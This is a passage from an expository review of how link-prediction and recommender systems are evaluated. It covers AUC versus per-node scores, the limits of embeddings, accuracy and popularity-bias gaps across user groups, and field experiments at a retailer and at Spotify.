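Matching degrees changes which node pairs are tested but keeps AUC as the metric. *Link prediction using low-dimensional node embeddings* (Menand and Seshadhri, 2024) argues for dropping AUC altogether. AUC can be high even when the top of the list is useless, as with the film ranked 100th out of 10,000, and this problem gets worse as links become rarer.

Their alternative, VCMPR (vertex-centric maximum of precision and recall), scores a separate list for each node. The method ranks all the other nodes as possible partners, leaving out those already linked in the training data. The score is:

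VCMPR at k = hidden links in the top k / the smaller of k and the node's number of hidden links

If Ann has three hidden links and two of them are in her top ten, she scores 2/3, or 0.67. If a hub has 50 hidden links and four of them are in its top ten, it scores 4/10, or 0.40. The divisor is the smaller of ten and the number of hidden links, so the best possible list would score 1 for either node. The tester then averages the scores over nodes.

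The average VCMPR also weights nodes equally, whereas in the ordinary AUC each hidden link counts once, so a node with 100 hidden links has 100 times the influence of a node with one.

The table shows some results for ogbl-collab, a widely used benchmark network of 235,000 researchers and their collaborations. Adamic–Adar counts shared neighbours but gives less weight to those with many links. HOP-Rec, BoostNE, HPE and Walklets represent each node as a short vector, called an embedding. Hits at 50, the benchmark's recommended measure, is the share of hidden links that score higher than the 50th-highest-scoring pair in a single list of random unlinked pairs.

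| Method | AUC | Average VCMPR at 10 | Hits at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOP-Rec | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| BoostNE | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| HPE | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Walklets | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Common neighbours | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Adamic–Adar | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

BoostNE beats common neighbours by nine points of AUC, but almost none of BoostNE's top-ten suggestions are right. A researcher looking for new collaborators would be much better off using common neighbours, which simply counts shared connections.

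Common neighbours has a modest AUC because it can't rank pairs that have no neighbour in common, and random pairs in a network this sparse almost never have one. A method that finds a shared neighbour for two thirds of the hidden links and ranks the rest at random would therefore have an AUC of about 0.83. The random ranking lowers the AUC a lot but rarely affects anyone's top ten.

HOP-Rec had the highest AUC on this network and tied for the highest VCMPR, so choosing a method by AUC would also have given one of the best by VCMPR. That was not true on DBLP, a network of 317,000 computer scientists in which coauthors are linked. Role2Vec, another embedding method, had the highest AUC there, 0.98, but its VCMPR at 10 was only 0.52, while Adamic–Adar had an AUC of 0.92 and a VCMPR of 0.70.

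These reversals don't show that BoostNE or Role2Vec relied on degree. VCMPR differs from the usual AUC in what it ranks, how much weight it gives the top places and how much weight it gives each node, and Menand and Seshadhri did not separate the effects of these three differences.

Aiyappa and colleagues used the same per-node score to check degree-matched AUC. They treated each network as a recommendation task, in which a method suggests partners for every node, and ranked the methods by this score. Degree-matched AUC gave a ranking closer to this one than ordinary AUC did, which supports degree matching when the goal is to recommend links. But a recommendation counted as good only if it matched a hidden link from the same network, so the check can't correct for links that nobody had a chance to form or record.

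A low VCMPR doesn't always mean a method is bad. Menand and Seshadhri built an artificial network of 200 groups of 50 nodes. Two nodes in the same group had a 30% chance of a link, and nodes in different groups had almost none. AUCs reached 0.99 but the best average VCMPR at 10 was 0.26, and they present this as evidence that AUC hides poor predictions. However, the links within each group were random, so no method could tell which pairs in a group would be linked.

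No method could have done much better, because the links within each group were random. Each node links to about 15 of the 49 others in its group, and about 12 of those links are in the training data. That leaves 37 candidates, three of which have a hidden link to the node, and nothing in the network distinguishes those three from the rest. Any ten of the 37 would include 27% of the hidden links on average. The best methods were already close to this limit, so VCMPR is more useful for comparing methods on one network than as a score out of 1.

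### Whether short vectors are the cause

An embedding method gives every node a vector, typically 128 numbers long. It usually scores a pair of nodes by the dot product of their vectors, as matrix factorisation does for a user and a film. Menand and Seshadhri argue that such vectors are too short to represent a large network in which each node has only a few links.

Their theorem concerns "significant" pairs of nodes, in which each node stands out for the other. Ben stands out for Ann if their dot product makes up at least a fixed share, such as 1%, of the total of Ann's dot products with all other nodes, ignoring minus signs. According to the theorem, if the number of significant pairs grows in proportion to the number of nodes, the length of the vectors must grow almost in proportion too. A network of a million nodes would then need vectors far longer than 128 numbers, even if only half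 of the nodes were in a significant pair.

The proof compares a vector's dot product with itself, which is its squared length, to its dot products with other nodes' vectors. If the largest of these other products is a fixed share of the total, the rest can't add up to very much. A table of dot products with large diagonal entries and little elsewhere resembles one in which every node has a direction to itself, and that takes nearly as many dimensions as there are nodes.

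But significance depends on a share of the total, while VCMPR depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a network has 500,000 couples, and the partners in each couple share a random vector of length 1 in 128 dimensions. Ann's dot product with her partner is 1. Her products with strangers are typically about 0.07 in size, but there are about a million of them, so their sizes add up to about 70,000. Her partner accounts for roughly 0.001% of the total, which isn't significant under any sensible threshold. Yet hardly any stranger would score above 0.5, so her partner ranks first and her VCMPR is perfect.

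The theorem therefore rules out finding links by sampling in proportion to the scores, but it doesn't rule out a good ranking. Real networks are harder than separate couples because people belong to overlapping circles. For each node in a network of bloggers, Menand and Seshadhri calculated the average dot product with its hidden neighbours and with its 50 highest-scoring non-neighbours. For three embedding methods, the average was higher with the non-neighbours for most nodes. This is direct evidence against those methods and doesn't depend on the theorem. But common neighbours and Adamic–Adar, which use no vectors, had VCMPR at 10 scores of only 0.26 and 0.27 on the same network, so short vectors can't fully explain the poor results.

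Using the dot product of one vector per node is also a choice. Chanpuriya and colleagues showed in 2020 that many such limits come from giving each node a single vector, as Chuang and Chaintreau (2026) recount in *Information Loss and Disparate Effects in Network Embeddings*. Short embeddings can represent much more if each node has two vectors and the score multiplies one node's first vector by the other node's second. Menand and Seshadhri knew of this result and replied that it was unclear how to use it for undirected links, since the score from Ann to Ben can differ from the score from Ben to Ann.

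### Protein and drug networks

Per-node lists suit a site that recommends friends, but a biologist may want to find new interactions between any proteins. Menand and Seshadhri acknowledge that their score may not be meaningful for that purpose.

They tested two networks of protein interactions anyway, and the AUCs were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, low enough for a biologist to see that the predictions were weak. On BioPlex, a network of 11,000 human proteins, Walklets and HOP-Rec had AUCs above 0.85, but each scored below 0.2 on VCMPR at 10. NetMF, a matrix factorisation method, scored higher than Walklets on VCMPR despite a lower AUC.

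On a network of drug interactions, however, the two scores were close for the leading methods. The network contains 4,270 drugs, each interacting with 625 others on average. With so many links, there are plenty of correct answers to fill the top of each list. The complaint about AUC applies most strongly to networks where links are rare.

In biology, a protein may have many recorded interactions because it binds to many others or because laboratories have tested it more often. A predictor that has learned which proteins are well studied could score well on held-out interactions but help little with a protein that nobody has studied.

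### When an embedding squeezes the smaller group

An embedding can also treat two groups differently when the test has no degree bias. Chuang and Chaintreau study artificial networks made of two communities and calculate the dot products that training would converge to. In their opening example, 70% of people belong to one community and 30% to the other. Any two people in the same community have a 10% chance of a link, and there are no links between the communities.

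Training converts each dot product into a probability with the logistic function, which turns 0 into 0.5, positive numbers into probabilities above 0.5 and negative numbers into probabilities below 0.5. It then penalises the gap between those probabilities and the actual links.

Training gives everyone in a community the same vector because they all have the same link probabilities. The dot product of a vector with itself can't be negative, so the predicted probability of a link within a community can't go below 0.5, although the true probability is 0.1. To predict few links between the communities, training has to point their vectors in opposite directions and make them longer, but longer vectors push the predictions within each community further above 0.1.

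One of the two vectors has to take most of that extra length. Pairs within the larger community make up 49% of all pairs (0.7 × 0.7), and pairs within the smaller one make up 9% (0.3 × 0.3). Errors on the smaller community add much less to the total, so training lengthens its vector more. The equations in the paper give these predictions:

| Pair | Share of all pairs | True chance of a link | Predicted chance |
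|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the larger community | 49% | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Both in the smaller community | 9% | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| One in each | 42% | 0 | 0.46 |

The model over-predicts links everywhere, and most of all in the smaller community. Longer vectors wouldn't help, because the result holds for any number of dimensions. This is the same conflict between groups as in the mathematical models, and here the dot product forces the compromise.

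The embedding ranks every pair in the smaller community above every pair in the larger one, yet its AUC on this network is 0.72, the same as if it had scored all within-community pairs equally. The proportion of pairs that are real links is the same in both communities, so ranking one above the other raises AUC as much as it lowers it. But if a site used the embedding's scores to suggest the most likely new friendships overall, it would suggest those in the smaller community before any in the larger one.

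Being sparser affects a community in the same way as being smaller. When the smaller community is also the denser one, the two effects oppose each other, and either can be stronger. The embedding also discards information that no later step can recover. A sparse network and a much denser one can have identical vectors, so a link predictor given only the vectors cannot tell which network they came from.

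To test whether this also happened in real networks, Chuang and Chaintreau embedded Facebook friendships from 2005 at 100 American universities, keeping only students in the classes of 2005 and 2008. Over-prediction was consistently larger for smaller and sparser classes. The size of the imbalance correlated strongly with the theory's prediction, which used only the density of friendships within and between the two classes. They also cite an earlier study of FairWalk, a fairness method. Before any correction, the predicted links within the minority gender, 37% of users, were twice as dense as those within the majority, although the original densities were similar.

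Over-prediction could help members of a small community by bringing them more suggestions and reducing inequality in the number of links, or harm them by filling their lists with people they have no reason to know. Chuang and Chaintreau leave that judgment to whoever uses the system. Their theory covers a simple training method that samples nodes uniformly, and they have yet to extend it to popular methods such as DeepWalk and node2vec, which sample by random walks.

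### Whether nodes with few links do worse

A test that rewards degree might hide poor results for nodes with few links. *A Topological Perspective on Demystifying GNN-Based Link Prediction Performance* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) grouped nodes by degree and scored graph neural networks on each group. It ranked every node's candidates against the whole network, as in a recommender test, rather than against random unlinked pairs.

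On the collaboration network, average performance fell as node degree rose, on every metric used. On Citation2, a large citation network, performance rose with degree and then fell. When the nodes were also split at thresholds from one link to ten, performance on both networks was better for nodes below the threshold than for those above it in every case.

The choice of metric affects this kind of comparison. Wang and colleagues prove that an untrained predictor's precision rises in proportion to a node's degree. Suppose a predictor picks ten candidates at random out of 1,000. Its expected precision is 0.1% for a node with one hidden link and 5% for a node with 50. In a table of precision by degree, the predictor would appear to work 50 times better for hubs, even though it uses no information about either node.

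Recall has the opposite problem. The random predictor's expected recall is 1% for both nodes, but a perfect predictor with a list of ten would have a recall of 100% for the node with one hidden link and only 20% for the node with 50. The length of the list could therefore explain a fall in recall as degree rises. But it can't explain why precision also fell on the collaboration network.

Wang and colleagues found that link prediction performance correlates 82% more strongly with a node's topological concentration than with its degree. Topological concentration measures how much the network around a node overlaps with the network around each of its neighbours. If a junior researcher's four co-authors all work together, the next co-author is easy to predict, because it will probably be someone from the same circle. The next co-author of a senior researcher with 60 co-authors in unrelated fields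 is much harder to predict.

*Node Duplication Improves Cold-start Link Prediction* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite pattern, with graph neural networks struggling on low-degree nodes despite strong overall results, and proposes a method to improve performance on those nodes. The two papers share some researchers. The direction of the gap probably depends on the network, the model and the metric, so developers can't assume that the nodes a link predictor handles badly are the ones with the fewest links.

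## Which users and items get worse recommendations

To find out whether a recommender serves some people badly, researchers group its users by age, gender or taste and score the recommendations for each group separately. The largest group often gets the most accurate recommendations, but changing the test can reverse this pattern.

### Age and gender

*The Demographics of Cool* (Ekstrand and Pera, 2017) compared groups of users on two datasets. MovieLens-1M has a million ratings of 3,900 films by 6,040 people. The Last.fm data cover 359,347 listeners and 294,015 artists. Most users in both were men, and the largest age group was 25 to 34 on MovieLens and 18 to 24 on Last.fm.

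The study compared a popularity list, two nearest-neighbour methods (one comparing users and one comparing items) and Funk-SVD. It scored them by mean reciprocal rank, in which each user's score is 1 if the first hit is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second, 1/3 if it is in third, and so on, and these scores are averaged. Several methods scored moderately higher for the largest groups, and the average over all users followed the largest group's score most closely.

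Ekstrand and Pera then ran a test designed to cancel out popularity bias, in which they chose the hidden records by item instead of by user. Several of the smaller groups, especially age groups, scored substantially higher than the larger ones. A developer who switched from the first test to this one would stop worrying about the small groups and start worrying about the large ones. Ekstrand and Pera say it is still unclear which test better reflects users' experience.

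A fuller study by Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, again found differences between groups. Accuracy differed by gender on both datasets and by age on one. These differences sometimes corresponded to group size, but not always.

A 2021 reproduction found that recommendations got steadily worse as users got older and were worse for women than for men. Both differences were significant. Group size alone doesn't explain the steady decline with age, because the youngest users were not the largest group in either MovieLens-1M or the Last.fm data.

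The gender gap might exist because men rate more films, which gives the recommender more data about them. A Boise State University analysis of the MovieLens results tested this by predicting each user's NDCG from the number of films they had rated, then subtracting the prediction from the actual score. Recommendations were still more accurate for men after this adjustment, and the differences between age groups also remained.

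*Investigating Potential Factors Associated with Gender Discrimination in Collaborative Recommender Systems* (2020) tested another explanation, that people with unusual rating habits are harder to predict. Unusual habits were related to accuracy among men, but they did not explain why women got less accurate recommendations. Films that women prefer may have fewer ratings because most users are men, but neither analysis tested that.

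Women may also get recommendations that lean further towards popular items. Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems*, tested seven algorithms and found that most intensified popularity bias for women. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that SLIM, which learns links between items, was the only personalised method that did not. Resampling the training data, a common way to reduce bias, kept accuracy the same but improved the fairness scores only slightly.

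### Users with niche tastes

Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, grouped MovieLens users by the share of popular films among those they had rated. They counted a film as popular if it was in the top 20% by number of ratings. They called the fifth of users with the lowest share "niche", and more than half of the films these users had rated were unpopular. The fifth with the highest share were "blockbuster-focused", and popular films made up more than 85% of their ratings on average. The remaining users were called "diverse".

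The researchers then compared the popularity of each group's past films with the popularity of the films recommended to it. A film's popularity is the share of all users who have rated it.

popularity gap = (average popularity of recommendations − average popularity of history) / average popularity of history

Suppose Ann has rated four films that 2%, 4%, 10% and 24% of users have rated, respectively. Their average popularity is 10%. The system recommends five films with popularities of 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, which average 30%. Her popularity gap is (30 − 10)/10 = 2, so her recommendations are on average three times as popular as the films she has rated. A gap of 0 would mean that the two averages match. To find the gap for a whole group, the researchers average each of the two figures over the group's users and then apply the formula.

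This is close to Steck's calibration, but with popularity in place of genre. The researchers tested two nearest-neighbour methods, two forms of matrix factorisation, a popularity list and random recommendations. Niche users had the largest gap under every method. The popularity list produced the largest gaps overall, followed by the nearest-neighbour method that compares items. Recommendations from SVD++, a matrix factorisation method, came closest to the mix of popular and unpopular films that users had rated.

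Part of the difference between groups comes from the formula. If Ben's history has an average popularity of 25% and he gets the same five films as Ann, his gap is (30 − 25)/25 = 0.2, a tenth of hers. Any system that gives everyone the same list will show the largest gap for niche users. The system treats Ann and Ben the same, although the list matches Ann's history less well. The study did not measure accuracy for each group, so it doesn't show that niche users got fewer films they liked.

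Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2020), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, measured accuracy by group. They divided 3,000 Last.fm listeners equally into people with niche, middling and mainstream tastes, based on how much each person's listening overlapped with that of all Last.fm users in the data. Niche listeners got the least accurate predictions from all four personalised algorithms.

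However, the popularity gap differed clearly between the groups only with the popularity list. The researchers suggest this was because their data had 352,805 artists, compared with 3,900 films on MovieLens. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues, 2021) cites the music study as finding the same pattern as the film study. But the music study found almost none of the difference in popularity that the film study found. The difference it found was in accuracy, which the film study did not measure by group.

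Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, tried to explain the disagreement by rerunning both studies and a third, on books, that had found larger popularity gaps for readers with niche tastes. The three studies differed in their data, algorithms, user groupings and test procedures. Daniil and colleagues found that all four mattered, but that the test procedure accounted for much of the disagreement. Some algorithms trained on the same data favoured popular items under one procedure but not another.

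### Whether the most accurate method is worse for some groups

These differences between groups are all hidden gaps. We can find a rank reversal only by comparing several algorithms within each group, which Kowald and colleagues' results let us do. Their algorithms predicted how often each person had played an artist, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table gives the average error, so lower is better.

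| Listeners | NMF | UserItemAvg | UserKNNAvg | UserKNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche | 38.5 | 43.0 | 46.6 | 49.8 |
| Middling | 30.6 | 33.9 | 37.6 | 42.5 |
| Mainstream | 37.3 | 40.7 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| All | 34.9 | 38.6 | 41.9 | 45.7 |

NMF is a form of matrix factorisation, UserItemAvg uses only average play counts, UserKNN is a nearest-neighbour method, and UserKNNAvg combines the last two.

The four algorithms rank in the same order in every group, so a developer who chose NMF for its low overall error would also have chosen the best of them for niche listeners. NMF also had the smallest difference between niche and mainstream listeners, at 1.2 points compared with 2.3 to 3.8 for the others, and the smallest popularity gaps.

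The three groups were the same size, so the higher errors for niche listeners were not caused by there being fewer of them in the data. The middling group had lower errors than both the niche and mainstream groups. Kowald and colleagues think this is probably because its members had listened to more artists, about 715 each compared with about 500 in the other groups. These errors are for predicted play counts, and the algorithms might rank differently on another measure, such as how many of the top ten recommended artists a listener enjoyed.

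Ekstrand and Pera compared two versions of the item-based nearest-neighbour method on Last.fm data. One used the number of times each person had played an artist, and the other used only whether they had played the artist at all. Using play counts made recommendations more accurate for some age groups and less accurate for others, so either choice would give some listeners the less accurate version. The differences were small, though, and both versions use the same basic method.

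*RouteRec* (2026) compares BM25, a formula for matching text, with SASRec, a recommender that uses the order of a user's past interactions. The hit rate is the share of users with a hit in their top ten recommendations.

| Users | BM25 hit rate | SASRec hit rate | BM25 NDCG | SASRec NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short histories (250) | 0.256 | 0.220 | 0.115 | 0.123 |
| Cold-start (26) | 0.231 | 0.269 | 0.110 | 0.190 |
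| Long-tail (18) | 0.333 | 0.278 | 0.187 | 0.158 |

BM25 has a higher hit rate than SASRec for users with short histories. SASRec has the higher hit rate for cold-start users, but by only one user, with hits for seven of the 26 compared with six for BM25. SASRec leads on NDCG in every group except the long-tail group, which has only 18 users. The cold-start and long-tail groups are too small to show whether either exception would recur with other users.

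The researchers also built a system that tries to pick the better recommender for each user. It had a lower hit rate than BM25 in every group except the long-tail one. Even if different users need different recommenders, it can be hard to tell in advance which one a particular user needs.

The film study can't show a reversal because the researchers tuned the four main algorithms to a similar precision, about 0.1. It does show that algorithms with similar precision can differ considerably in how well they match users' tastes for popular items. Lesota and colleagues found that algorithms that amplified popularity bias less did not necessarily have a lower NDCG. When the less biased algorithm's NDCG is no lower, a developer could choose it without losing measured accuracy.

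None of these studies shows a selection effect, because none compares what happens when developers choose systems by different scores. Ekstrand and Pera describe how one could arise. The most active and numerous users have the most influence on which items become popular. A test that gives higher scores for recommending popular items therefore also gives higher scores to algorithms that suit those users, and developers who rely on the test will tend to choose those algorithms.

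### Which items and creators get shown

Recommenders may show users only a few of the available items, and researchers can measure this by grouping items by popularity. In a 2021 study, Abdollahpouri and colleagues took the 111 most popular films on MovieLens, which made up less than 3% of the catalogue but had just over 20% of the ratings. They then calculated how many of each algorithm's recommendations were for those films.

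| Algorithm | Share of recommendations going to the top 111 films |
|---|---|
| Popularity list | 100% |
| Nearest neighbour, comparing items | 100% |
| Biased matrix factorisation | More than 74% |
| RankALS (matrix factorisation trained to rank) | More than 64% |

The least popular films, which together also had about 20% of the ratings, did not appear at all.

The nearest-neighbour method recommended only the 111 most popular films, even to the users with the most niche tastes. Some concentration on popular films would be reasonable, but this is harder to defend.

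Less exposure can also mean less income for creators, because streaming services usually pay them according to how much people play their work. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work finding that recommenders biased towards popular music reinforce the under-representation of female artists.

*Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018) found that common collaborative-filtering algorithms differed in the gender balance of the authors they recommended, and in how that balance related to the one in each reader's own history. So the effect on women authors depends partly on the choice of algorithm, and an accuracy score would not show it.

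If a site guarantees less popular items a minimum amount of exposure, it has to show them to some users. In the worst case, users whose tastes the site doesn't know, such as new customers, get the items that people in general like least.

### Matching each user's taste for popular items

Total exposure also doesn't show who sees each item. Abdollahpouri and colleagues give an example with two algorithms and three users, one who likes blockbusters, one who likes obscure films and one in between. Both algorithms recommend the same 11 films, each the same number of times. One gives obscure films to the blockbuster fan and blockbusters to the fan of obscure films, while the other matches the films to users' tastes much better. The two algorithms have the same coverage, Gini index and average popularity.

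The researchers therefore proposed a measure called user popularity deviation. It divides items into three classes (popular, middling and obscure) and compares each class's share of the user's history with its share of the recommendations. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two sets of shares from their midpoint. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 when the shares are identical to 1 when the two sets have no class in common.

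Take a user whose history is 30% popular, 20% middling and 50% obscure.

| List of ten | Deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 popular, 2 middling, 5 obscure | 0 |
| 7 popular, 2 middling, 1 obscure | 0.16 |
| 10 popular | 0.49 |

The researchers also built a method that reorders each user's recommendations to bring the shares closer to those in the user's history. On two datasets, it did better on this measure than earlier corrections for popularity bias. It also improved the usual item-based measures.

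Schirmer and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Music, point out two problems with the deviation score. It gives the same result whether the recommendations are too popular or too obscure. For example, a user whose films are 70% popular, 20% middling and 10% obscure, and who is recommended three popular, two middling and five obscure ones, would also score 0.16. It also ignores differences within a class, so replacing the most popular film in a class with the least popular one doesn't change the score.

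The popularity gap does show the direction, but it compares only averages. If a user has seen one film with a popularity of 1% and another with 39%, a list of films that each have a popularity of 20% would have a gap of 0, even though it includes neither the obscure nor the famous films the user likes.

To address these problems, Schirmer and colleagues compare the whole distribution of popularity in the user's history with the distribution in the recommendations. They also propose SPREE, a correction for recommenders that use transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. SPREE finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to popularity, and shifts those numbers along it when the model makes recommendations. The size of the shift depends on an estimate of how biased the results are for that user, so SPREE doesn't push everyone towards obscure items.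 It also doesn't require retraining the model.

Across several datasets, SPREE consistently brought recommendations closer to users' past taste for popular items while preserving their quality. It also balanced these two goals better than the other corrections tested. The tests were offline, so they didn't measure whether listeners preferred the new recommendations.

A user's history is also an imperfect guide to how much they like popular items. Abdollahpouri and colleagues found in 2019 that popular films made up a smaller share of the ratings of people who had rated more films, and noted that heavy viewers eventually run out of popular films. Some "niche" users may therefore just be people who watch a lot of films. The history also depends on what the site has already recommended, so recommendations that match it could preserve an existing bias.

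### Whether popular recommendations are bad for users

All these measures treat a difference between a user's history and their recommendations as a fault, but users may not mind it. Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on popularity bias and found that most assumed a focus on popular items was a problem, whatever the application. Few considered when it would harm anyone, and user studies and field tests were very rare.

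Whether popularity bias matters depends on what the recommender is for. The review gives several cases in which popular recommendations help. A site knows little about a new user, so well-known items are a sensible first guess. Very obscure suggestions can put people off, and a few familiar titles may help users trust the rest. But a music service that only recommends songs its listeners already know doesn't help them discover anything, and a social network that promotes whatever gets the most attention may spread false stories.

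A recommender can also do well on a fairness measure while being useless. On Last.fm, Kowald and colleagues found that NMF and random recommendations were the two fairest methods by the popularity gap. NMF was also the most accurate of the personalised methods, but random recommendations ignore the listener. Anyone who chose a system by the popularity gap alone could pick the random one.

*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) examines many fairness measures and finds that researchers often use them without knowing which recommendations would get the best or worst score. Some measures can't be calculated in certain cases because they would require dividing by zero. Others have a best score that no real set of recommendations can reach.

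The Gini index can have this last problem. If 100 users each get ten recommendations from a catalogue of 3,000 items, there are only 1,000 places to fill, so at least 2,000 items can't appear. Even if 1,000 different items appear once each, the index is 0.67 rather than the supposed best score of 0. A developer who didn't know this could mistake the most even distribution possible for a very unfair one.

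Rampisela also distinguishes fairness between groups from fairness between individuals. Suppose two age groups each have one user with an NDCG of 0.9 and one with 0.1. Both groups average 0.5, so comparing them would show no difference, even though half of the users get very poor recommendations.

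## Field experiments and simulations of recommenders in use

An offline test checks recommendations against choices people have already made. If a recommender suggests a film that Ann was going to watch anyway, the test counts a hit, even though the suggestion didn't change what she watched. To find out how a recommender changes what people watch or buy, researchers have to show different recommendations to similar people and compare what they do next.

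Companies use A/B tests to study recommenders in use, randomly assigning users to different versions of a site. Most of these tests last no more than a few weeks, so researchers use simulations to study what happens when a recommender keeps learning from choices it influenced.

### A retailer that sold more of nearly everything

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a two-week test from August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. The test covered 1.14 million users and 82,290 products. Most users saw no recommendations. About 137,000 saw a panel of products that buyers of the current item had also bought, and about 125,000 saw products that viewers of the current item had also viewed.

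Buyers who saw the "also bought" panel bought 5% more items each than buyers who saw no panel. The "also viewed" panel raised the number of items viewed by 11% but had little effect on purchases per buyer.

Sales also became more concentrated. Lee and Hosanagar calculated the Gini index over product subcategories, such as speakers and desktop computers. With the "also bought" panel, the index for purchases rose in 15 of the retailer's 16 departments, and the rise was statistically significant in seven. The table shows five of the departments.

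| Department | No panel | "Also bought" | "Also viewed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home and pets | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Toys | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Sports and recreation | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Movies, music and books | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Apparel | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Less popular subcategories nevertheless sold more than they did without recommendations. They lost market share only because sales of the popular ones rose by a larger percentage. Suppose a shop sells 90 copies of a popular book and 10 of a niche one each week, and recommendations raise these figures to 108 and 11. The niche book sells 10% more copies, but its share of sales falls from 10% to 9.2%. Its author is better off if paid per copy, but may be worse off if they need a place in the bestseller chart.

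The test could not show whether the extra purchases were good ones. It also missed anyone who saw a recommendation but bought the product after the two weeks ended.

### How each shopper's range can widen while the market's narrows

Aggregate diversity fell, but individual diversity did not consistently fall with it. Lee and Hosanagar built a network that linked two subcategories if the same person bought from both. With the "also bought" panel, the five best-selling subcategories were linked to 52 others on average, up from 36. Shoppers combined more kinds of product, but many added the same kinds. The five best-selling subcategories' share of purchases rose from 10.0% to 14.5%.

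Suppose four people each buy a different book, A, B, C or D. A recommender then leads the buyers of B, C and D to buy A as well, and the buyer of A to buy B.

| | Books per person | Copies of A, B, C and D sold | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| After | 2 | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 0.42 |

Everyone reads more widely and no book sells fewer copies, but book A now accounts for half of all sales. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) had already shown in a theoretical model that this could happen. This pattern also explains why shoppers may say recommendations help them discover things even as sales become more concentrated.

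The retailer's data are much better evidence about the market than about individuals, because most buyers bought only one item during the test. One item is almost no evidence of the range of a buyer's tastes.

### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found the reverse pattern. In April and May 2019, Spotify tested podcast recommendations on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. Each saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. The control group saw the most popular podcasts among users of the same age group, gender and country. For the others, a neural network chose podcasts using each person's music listening and demographic details.

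| Measure | Effect of personalising |
|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.9% |
| Users who streamed at least one podcast | +36.3% |
| Variety of categories per listener | −11.5% |
| Differences between listeners | +6.0% |
| Gini index across the top 1,000 podcasts | From 0.692 to 0.642 |

The researchers measured the variety in each person's listening with Shannon entropy, −Σ s ln(s), where s is the share of the person's streams in each category. Someone who splits their listening equally between comedy and news scores 0.69, someone who splits it 80 to 20 scores 0.50, and someone who hears only comedy scores 0. To measure differences between listeners, the researchers compared each person's category shares with the group's average shares.

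The 11.5% fall comes from comparing only people who streamed something, and the recommendations changed who those people were. So Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast under either version. Entropy in this group fell by 0.07, about a third of the difference between a 50 to 50 split and an 80 to 20 split. Average entropy across all users, including those who streamed nothing and so scored zero, rose by 21% because personalised recommendations led more people to try a podcast.

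Entropy also depends on how creators label their podcasts. Someone who streams a single podcast with four category labels scores 1.39, twice the score of someone who streams one comedy podcast and one news podcast. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall came from people choosing podcasts with fewer labels.

The effects shrank quickly after the test, and some disappeared. But Spotify had briefly removed the row of recommendations, so this does not show what months of personalised recommendations would do.

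### Why the two experiments disagree

Holtz and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ partly because they measured diversity differently. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Gini index rose at the retailer and fell at Spotify.

The comparison groups also differed. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw a popularity list of ten podcasts that was the same for everyone in a demographic group. Replacing that list with personalised recommendations was likely to spread listening over more podcasts. The retailer's test measured the effect of adding a recommender and Spotify's measured the effect of personalising one, so both results could hold on the same site.

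A popularity list may also give each person more variety than a personalised one, because it mixes the favourites of many people. This could explain why individual diversity fell at Spotify, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

### Listening habits and staying with a service

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) studied music listening by more than 100 million users. The researchers represented each song as a vector, placing songs close together if people often put them in the same playlists. A listener's score is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the songs they play and the mean of those vectors. Lower scores mean more varied listening. If Ann plays only one song, her score is 1. If she divides her time equally between two songs whose vectors are at right angles, it is 0.71.

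Among Spotify users who played similar numbers of songs, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service and up to 35 points more likely to become paying subscribers. Music that people chose themselves was typically more varied than music chosen by algorithms. Listeners whose tastes broadened over time also tended to shift away from algorithmic recommendations.

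These associations don't show that a more varied playlist would cause anyone to keep a subscription. People who care a lot about music may both explore more and keep their subscriptions. Whether recommendations raise or lower diversity could also depend on the kind of recommendation. *Follow the guides* (2021) reports that algorithmic and editorial recommendations on music platforms can have opposite effects on diversity, depending on the listener.

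Anderson and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment on how people responded to recommendations. Ranking songs by relevance was effective for all listeners, but much more so for those with narrow tastes. A service could therefore add variety for listeners with broad tastes while losing less immediate engagement than it would with narrower listeners.

### Live tests that added variety

Adding variety to recommendations and seeing how people respond is a better way to find out whether it helps. Recent tests of this kind have had mixed results.

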